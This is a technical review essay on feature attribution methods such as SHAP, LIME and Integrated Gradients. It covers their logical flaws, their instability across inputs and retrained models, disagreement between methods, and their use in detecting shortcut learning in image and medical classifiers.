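*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* began a series of papers by Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and later Olivier Létoffé that reject SHAP scores on logical grounds. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the argument with a model of two features that are each 0 or 1:

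- f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1
- f(0, 1) = 3/2
- f(0, 0) = −1/2

We explain the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Changing x2 alone leaves the output at 1. Changing x1 alone raises it to 3/2. If all four inputs are equally likely, the coalitions have these values:

| Present features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Feature x1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is 0. Feature x2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 1/4. x2 therefore gets all the credit, even though it makes no difference at this input.

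Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same scores, so choosing between them can't remove the problem. The problem also occurs in a model without jumps. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and its scores of 0 and 1/2 are just as lopsided. Marques-Silva and Huang show in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that the feature with the largest score can be irrelevant to the prediction.

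They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the current prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so {x1} is sufficient. It is the only minimal sufficient set, so x2 is irrelevant.

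### Corrected scores and their cost

*The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the usual value function for these results rather than the Shapley value itself. Létoffé and colleagues therefore keep Shapley's formula and replace the average output with a yes-or-no question:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the example, v is 1 whenever x1 is present, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In general, a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for categories with no numerical order, such as species.

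Scores based on which features are needed to guarantee a prediction discard the size and direction of every effect. In the model 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, where each input is 0 or 1, only (1, 1, 1) produces an output of 5, so all three features are needed to guarantee that output and each scores 1/3. The Shapley values, by contrast, are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which reflect the formula's coefficients. For continuous outputs, the user must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction, and a feature's relevance can depend on that choice.

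A feature can have a nonzero corrected score even if changing it wouldn't change the prediction. In "1 OR 1", either value alone makes the result 1, so each scores 1/2, but changing only one leaves the result at 1.

The scores are also difficult to compute. Checking whether a set is sufficient means ruling out exceptions among all possible inputs. Fast methods exist for some kinds of model, but not for complex ones, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact corrected scores. The program nuSHAP estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it looks for exceptions only in a sample of inputs, so its guarantees hold only for that sample.

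In tests on 11 datasets, nuSHAP averaged between 1.5 and 48.9 seconds per explanation. SHAP took almost no time on the smallest datasets and 281.3 seconds on images of handwritten digits. But nuSHAP reused the samples that SHAP had drawn, so the times are hard to compare.

The agreement between the two programs' rankings varied widely. On a scale where 1 means that the top features match perfectly, it averaged 0 for the digits and at most about 0.2 for several other datasets, but 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0.7 for another tree. Létoffé and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation. We should expect two different value functions to produce different rankings, and the difference doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

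### What SHAP's average does answer

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when they disagree with relevance. A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores were never meant to measure relevance. They divide the difference between a prediction and an average over a baseline, and for this purpose the scores of 0 and 1/4 are correct. We can check this by using each of the four inputs as the only baseline:

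| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **0** | **1/4** |

Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it by the same amount when x2 is 1, so x1's attribution, the average of these two effects, is zero. Feature x2 gets credit because changing it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x1 is 0. All of this is true, but most of it concerns inputs other than (1, 1).

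The answer to the critics' question is in the second row, which compares the input with one that differs only in x1 and gives x1 the whole difference of −1/2. In the income example, a baseline of $41,000 would give income a score of 50 minus the output at $41,000, which is the effect of a raise to $41,000 with the sign reversed. But SHAP adds nothing here, because we have to run the model on the changed input to compute these scores, and that already gives us the answer.

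The reply successfully defends the arithmetic, since the mistake is to read an average over distant comparisons as a statement about nearby changes. It defends how people use SHAP less well, because a rejected applicant usually does want to know about nearby changes, and a reader can't tell from a chart labelled "feature importance" that it shows something else.

Xuan and colleagues used interviews to test whether people's misreadings of attributions could be corrected. Showing participants charts of other kinds of explanation that contained the missing information did not reliably work, and neither did a chatbot that supplied it on request. Some participants used the new charts to confirm what they already believed. The researchers then built another chatbot that first tells users why the current chart can't answer their question and then offers an explanation that can.

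In an online study with 316 participants, half saw SHAP charts. They answered ten questions without a chatbot's help. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Preparation | Correct on the four answerable questions | Correct on all ten | Correct on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and a short note | 67.6% | 49.3% | about 37% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 79.2% | 61.5% | about 50% |
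| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 80.4% | 76.0% | about 73% |

Both chatbot groups spent around 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group, so extra attention may explain part of their advantage over the first group. It can't easily explain the gap between the two chatbots. Pointing out a limit seems to work much better when people also see what a suitable answer looks like.

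### Advice that has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) examines whether any attribution method, complete or not, can tell people how to change a model's decision. Recourse means a change that a person is able to make and that improves the decision enough to satisfy them. The paper calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever such a change exists, the scores point in the direction of one, whatever their size. It calls the method robust if the scores never jump when the input changes slightly.

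They proved that no single attribution method can have both properties for every continuous model. To see why, suppose the model's output is x², and a person can change x by up to 2 in either direction and wants to raise the output by at least 1.

- Below −3/4, only a move to the left works, so the score must be negative.
- Above 3/4, only a move to the right works, so the score must be positive.
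- In between, both moves work, so the score can have either sign but can't be zero.

A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero at some point in between, and there it indicates no direction even when increasing or decreasing the input would both work. The gradient of x², which is 2x, is zero at x = 0, although a move either way raises the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 does worse if we read its sign as a direction. Its score is x², which is positive on both sides of 0, so someone at x = −1 who followed it would increase x, even though no increase of up to 2 raises the output.

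Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a model that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although the model would have accepted the picture if the background had been dark enough.

The theorem holds for any distance that people can move and any reasonable measure of what they want. But it shows only that some models cause the conflict; linear classifiers don't. More generally, both properties are possible if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only acceptable inputs. The attribution can then point to the nearest acceptable input, which moves smoothly as the person's own input does. Few useful models are that simple, since adding a single squared feature can bring the conflict back.

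When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because the purpose of recourse is to give helpful advice. Counterfactual explanations, which show a similar input that gets the desired decision, provide such advice but are not robust. If a model accepts everything outside a circle, each point inside except the centre has a single nearest exit, but two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however similar they are. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options instead of one. Both people could then see exits to the left and right, and their lists would differ only slightly.

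## Why attributions change between methods, inputs and trained models

A loan applicant's attribution can change when an analyst switches methods, one entry on the application changes slightly, or the bank retrains its model, but only some of these changes in attribution are errors.

### Different methods, same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

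Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods give these top three features for the same prediction:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (−) |
| 2 | debt (−) | age (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | debt (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that both methods list, which is 3/3 here. Rank agreement also requires a feature to have the same position in both lists. Only income does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position, and is 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position, and is 0. The last two measures compare how the methods order any chosen set of features. For these three features, the rank correlation is 0.5, and 2/3 of the pairs are in the same order.

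The researchers applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used criminal defendants' records with seven features (the COMPAS dataset), German credit records with 20 features, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Sampling error can't explain this, because KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions and the other sampling methods ran until extra samples barely changed the scores.

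Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This split is expected from the definitions, since plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity while the other two measure contributions. A feature can rank first on one measure and low on the other without either ranking being wrong.

Agreement was worse for news articles, where the methods seldom put the same word in the same position. For most pairs, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which were compared over large image regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared over individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size matters, but they compared different methods at the two sizes, so the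 difference could also come from the methods.

Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. This fairly describes the conflict between gradients and contributions. But when two programs estimate the same Shapley values and return different numbers, at least one of them must be wrong, whichever axioms one prefers.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendants' records. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and could hide the surprising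 behaviour that an explanation is supposed to reveal.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts by arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

In the more recent case studies of *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME still sometimes gave attributions of different signs or sizes to the same range of a feature's values. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of a robust explanation. This seems reasonable as a first check, but the three methods are not independent. For example, KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial inputs, so they can agree on a score that mostly reflects how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data.

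*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to a model's training objective. Agreement is then weaker evidence that either explanation is faithful, because training rewarded agreement directly.

### Small changes to an input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by how far an attribution φ moves relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x

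The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. This is a local Lipschitz measure, and a large value means that a small change in the input can move the attribution a long way. The model max(x1, x2), with a baseline of zeros, shows how much the result depends on the method:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
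| (0.99, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The two inputs are about 0.014 apart. Between them, the gradient and Integrated Gradients change by 100 times that distance, while the Shapley values change by only that distance. The gradient's jump is accurate because the two features have swapped roles, and a slight change to whichever feature is smaller has no effect on the output.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby inputs that changed explanations most. In a photograph of a dog, a barely visible change moved the network's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the gradient map dramatically. In Boston housing data, LIME and SHAP each gave considerably different explanations for nearly identical records.

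They concluded that LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient methods. Some of that gap may be sampling error, since dividing even a small random error by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. They allowed only 40 evaluations per search for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the gradient methods, and a short search can miss the worst case.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how far Shapley values can move. Let K be the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. With a single baseline or the marginal rule, and n features:

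‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · K · ‖x − x′‖

The same limit holds for Banzhaf values and for attributions calculated by removing one feature at a time. For max(x1, x2), K is 1, so the Shapley values can move at most 2.8 times as far as the input. For a colour image with 150,528 channel values, the factor is 776, so the limit guarantees very little. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too loose.

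The conditional rule adds another source of instability, because changing a present feature also changes the likely values of the absent ones. This replaces K with K + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the conditional distribution shifts. With K = B = 1 and two normally distributed features of variance 1, K + 2BM is 1 if the features are independent, 3.1 if their correlation is 0.8 and about 11 if it is 0.99.

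Gradient methods need a stronger condition, a bound on how fast the gradient changes. The function max(x1, x2) doesn't meet it, because its gradient jumps where x1 = x2. A random forest's output itself changes in jumps, so it doesn't even have a finite K, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the forests' SHAP scores in the Boston experiment.

Lin and colleagues also found that training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce K, made Shapley values steadier by making the models steadier. SmoothGrad steadies explanations without retraining. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that the limit on how far its map can move is proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling the noise halves the limit. But more noise also makes the map describe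 a more blurred version of the model.

A stable map can be completely wrong. For example, a program that gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the input or model, is stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough that the correct scores are known. Of the three methods tested, LIME gave the least stable explanations, but they were the closest to the correct scores.

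People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a reassuring attribution from someone with an interest in the result needs independent checking.

### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. On average, x1 has the larger attribution in the model 1.2·x1 + 0.8·x2, while x2 has the larger attribution in the model 0.8·x1 + 1.2·x2. Each model's predictions differ from the outcome by 0.2·(x1 − x2). Because the features are nearly equal, the mean squared error is only 0.0016, or 0.04% of the outcome's variance. A little noise in the training data could easily determine which model training produces.

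In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a chance early split can have a lasting effect on which features the model uses. If an early tree happens to split on x1, it removes much of the signal that x1 shares with x2. Later trees then reduce the error less by splitting on x2.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

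- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model being explained gives it a higher score.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.)

The proof starts with two models, one that scores x1 above x2 and another that scores x2 above x1. A complete ranking must choose an order, say x1 above x2, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put x2 first, which is a contradiction. Choosing x2 above x1 conflicts with the first model in the same way.

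Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but it applies only when its assumption holds. They argue that it holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data, because swapping them in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated, but correlation matters because it lets the two models give them very different scores without losing accuracy.

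Highly correlated features can swap order of importance between models, but they don't always. In 50 boosted-tree models of breast cancer data, the tumour measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, where 50% means that both orders are equally common. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In Lending Club data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and their order was stable.

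Other studies find that the amount of disagreement varies. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares the feature rankings of models that understand street scenes with similar accuracy. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another.

### How large the imbalance can get

Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how unevenly boosted trees score two correlated features. If their correlation is ρ, the ratio of the higher score to the lower one is:

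1 / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.8 this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In a model with 100 trees that each make one split on one of the two features, the feature used first would get about 74 splits and the other about 26.

The formula assumes that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits, that the features are normally distributed, and that splitting on one removes all the signal it shares with the other. A single split can't do that, because it only separates high values from low ones. The ratios of split counts that the researchers measured in simulated data were therefore much smaller at high correlations:

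| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees three levels deep | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees six levels deep | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Even that seems to overstate its accuracy for three-level trees, whose ratio barely changes with the correlation. A corrected version for one-split trees multiplies ρ² by about 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.8 at ρ = 0.8. The theorem doesn't depend on either formula.

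The ratio also depends on the type of model. A lasso can keep one feature of a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so a feature used in one tree gains no advantage in the others, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### How common unstable rankings are

To find out how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5, and called a dataset unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

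A dataset counts as unstable if a single pair of features crosses the threshold, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions. Large datasets also have many more pairs that could cross it. The researchers consider 68% a lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But by their own figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 20 independent pairs like this would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable. The survey shows that instability is common, but the exact percentage means little.

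Fixing the random seed makes a ranking reproducible without making it more reliable. On the breast cancer data, 50 models trained with no random sampling of rows or columns gave identical rankings. When each model was trained on a different 80% of the rows, the ranking was unstable for 45 of the 435 pairs of features.

### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose a solution that gives up completeness. They train 25 models with different seeds, calculate each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average these values across the models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate among correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%.

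Averaged over enough models, interchangeable features get the same score, so the ranking should show them as tied. With 25 models the averages will still differ slightly, and the analyst needs a rule for calling a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between two features' scores by its standard error (the standard deviation of the gap across models divided by the square root of the number of models) and treat a result below 1.96 as a tie.

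Worst perimeter and worst area had average scores of 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. With 25 models that is 0.75 standard errors, so the features count as tied. Ranking them anyway would be risky, because rankings based on 25 models still had a flip rate of 29.8% for this pair. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but probably only because the researchers trained just 50, which leaves a single average to calculate. Bringing the flip rate down to 5% would take about 120 models, according to their formula.

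The averages describe what a training procedure tends to learn, but may not match any model it produces. In the copied-feature example, suppose half the models use only x1 and the other half use only x2. Their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), and the average is (1/4, 1/4), the same as the conditional scores. The average correctly shows that the features are interchangeable in the data, but it is wrong about every individual model, because each uses only one of them.

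Also averaging the models' predictions would not entirely remove this mismatch. Because SHAP values are additive, the combined model's values equal the average of the individual models' signed values, but Caraker and colleagues average absolute values. If a feature has a SHAP value of +1 in one of two models and −1 in the other, their method gives it 1, although its value in the combined model is 0.

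### When the change is real

An analyst can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, using different background samples, and found that 11% of the feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 networks trained with different seeds, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between the networks, and a more precise calculation would not have removed it.

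These differences do not always show up in the predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the method fixed and compared SHAP scores for models with matching predictions. It attributes much of the remaining disagreement to the type of model. Lin and colleagues' second theorem helps explain how this can happen. It limits the distance between two models' Shapley values to 2√n times the largest difference between their outputs. For marginal scores, that includes outputs on inputs that never occur, which is how x1 and 11·x1 − 10·x2 could have such different marginal scores in the copied-feature example. For conditional scores, the largest difference is taken over realistic inputs only.

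A method that gives every model the same explanation may be hiding differences between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality. LIME ranked the same feature first for all of them on almost every input, which the paper takes as a sign that the models reflect the feature's true importance. But LIME's explanations varied less between models than SHAP's on both datasets in the study, so its simple linear fits may also have missed real differences.

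Whether to report unstable details depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise, in a way that changes from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs the map to show this reliance, but someone using it to learn about the objects in the images should look for the features it uses consistently, and may want an explanation that is more stable than the model.

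The same choice arises when a bank has to tell people why it rejected them. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason depended on which model was used. Averaging the scores across models gave each applicant one stable reason, but for some of them it was not the main reason in the model that had rejected them. An applicant who asks why that model rejected them needs the scores from that model, along with a warning that another training run might have given a different reason.

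## Using attributions to find faults and make decisions

A model can do well on test data because of a coincidence in how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. Hans failed when he couldn't see a face. Attributions have exposed several models that relied on similar coincidences.

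### A source tag in horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local patterns in an image. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

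Layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different maps for the neural network and the older classifier. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's map of one horse photograph highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

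To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images. When they removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse. The edits are stronger evidence than the map because they directly test what the classifier responds to, but the map was needed to identify what to edit.

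Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is slow, so the researchers also grouped similar maps automatically and inspected each group. This revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they examined maps for all 20 classes by hand. For some aeroplanes, the maps highlighted the padding that software had added to make the image square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

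*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used related techniques on models that learn without labels and found that Clever Hans effects are widespread. Developers can build many applications on one such model, so all of them may inherit its faults.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different region.

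The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges and the laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side), whose style differed between the two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predictions shifted towards the class that each marker usually accompanied. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so tampering with the image didn't by itself explain the shift.

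They also warn that testing a model at another hospital may not reveal every shortcut. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

A saliency map alone does not establish whether a network relied on the features it highlights. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps highlighted the lower lungs but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which the study describes as possible shortcuts. The network may have relied on the tubes, or the map may have picked out their sharp edges. Removing a tube from the image and rerunning the network would help distinguish between these explanations.

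### Hospital records and model monitoring

Lundberg and colleagues used TreeSHAP to monitor a model that predicted how long a surgical patient would spend in the operating room. The data covered 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three.

They explained the model's loss instead of its predictions. A negative score then means that a feature makes the prediction more accurate, and a positive score means it makes the prediction worse.

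| Feature | What the scores showed | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room 6 | The feature suddenly began to increase the error | The researchers had deliberately swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 at that point |
| General anaesthesia | A short spike in the error | Hospital staff's records system had a broken link that left the field blank |
| Atrial fibrillation procedure | The feature slowly became less useful, then harmful | The procedure had become much shorter, after changes in equipment and staffing |

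The swapped rooms couldn't be detected from the model's total error, because they accounted for few of the procedures. The other two problems are stronger evidence, since the researchers didn't know about them beforehand and had to go back to the hospital to find the causes. This kind of monitoring requires knowing the true outcomes, which takes hours for an operation but could take decades for a model that predicts deaths.

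Lundberg and colleagues studied such a model, using 79 features of 14,407 Americans followed for about 20 years. High blood protein mattered little on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. High blood pressure added more risk for younger people than for older ones. Predicted risk began to climb at a systolic blood pressure between 120 and 140, consistent with earlier medical research.

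Agreement with known medicine is a weaker check than editing an image or tracing a broken database link. It suggests that the model learned something sensible, but it can't confirm a new pattern. In a kidney disease model, for example, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. Lundberg and colleagues take this as support for a role of inflammation, but that idea would need testing in other patients.

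### Differences between groups

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a way to look for unequal treatment. An auditor trains a classifier to predict a person's protected attribute, such as sex, from the SHAP values of the audited model's prediction. If income adds 2 points for men and subtracts 2 for women, while job history does the opposite, the predictions are equal on average, but the classifier can easily distinguish the groups.

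If a second classifier can guess a person's group from the model's attributions, Ferrara takes this as proof that the model treats the groups differently. That conclusion depends on what counts as treatment. A linear model that applies the same weights to everyone will still give income higher attributions in the group that earns more, and the second classifier can detect this. An auditor can use the test to decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether using income is justified.

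### Faults that researchers planted

The successes above don't show how often attributions miss a fault. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers tested 15 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, and concluded that all of them revealed this fault.

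The results are less uniform than this suggests. Thirteen methods had a similarity between 0.44 and 0.70 to an ideal map that covers the whole background evenly, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 when the ideal map used the method's own attribution for the empty background, but this second comparison mostly shows that adding an animal barely changed the map.

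Mislabelled training examples were harder to find. After the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

In one study, 54 people played quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on image backgrounds, the median was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. People who know less about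 a model's subject may have to rely more on the maps.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the bird and dog experiment, don't know where to look. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as clean if it switched fewer than 10%.

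The table compares maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Scores closer to 1 mean greater similarity.

| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, clean model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

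Every method highlighted the tag in the faulty models, but also to a large extent in models that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps were slightly closer to the ideal for the clean model than for the faulty one. A bright tag in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

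A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for such images and concluded that the maps would not alert the user. For hand X-rays, the similarity of 0.75 between guided backpropagation's maps supports this. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which are weak on the researchers' own scale. However, a user with only one model could not make this comparison.

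The researchers then showed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants learned in advance which false cues a model might use. The table gives the median rating for faulty models, where 5 means the participant would "definitely" recommend the model.

| Explanation | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
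| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". SmoothGrad made participants more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the faulty models, even when they also had a warning. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected them.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity scores. In a simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map and perfect maps scored 1, so small gaps between methods are hard to interpret.

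Cardozo and colleagues instead tested how well a computer could detect faulty models from their maps. For each type of cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on simple drawings of shapes. They trained a classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining models. It correctly identified whether a map came from a faulty model 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

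The classifier did even better on images that belonged to the faulty class but lacked the cue, scoring 84%, 90% and 86%. A model that has learned to rely on a stripe may be sensitive to the place where the stripe would normally appear. People often couldn't see the differences the classifier used, so the maps contained more information than a viewer could extract.

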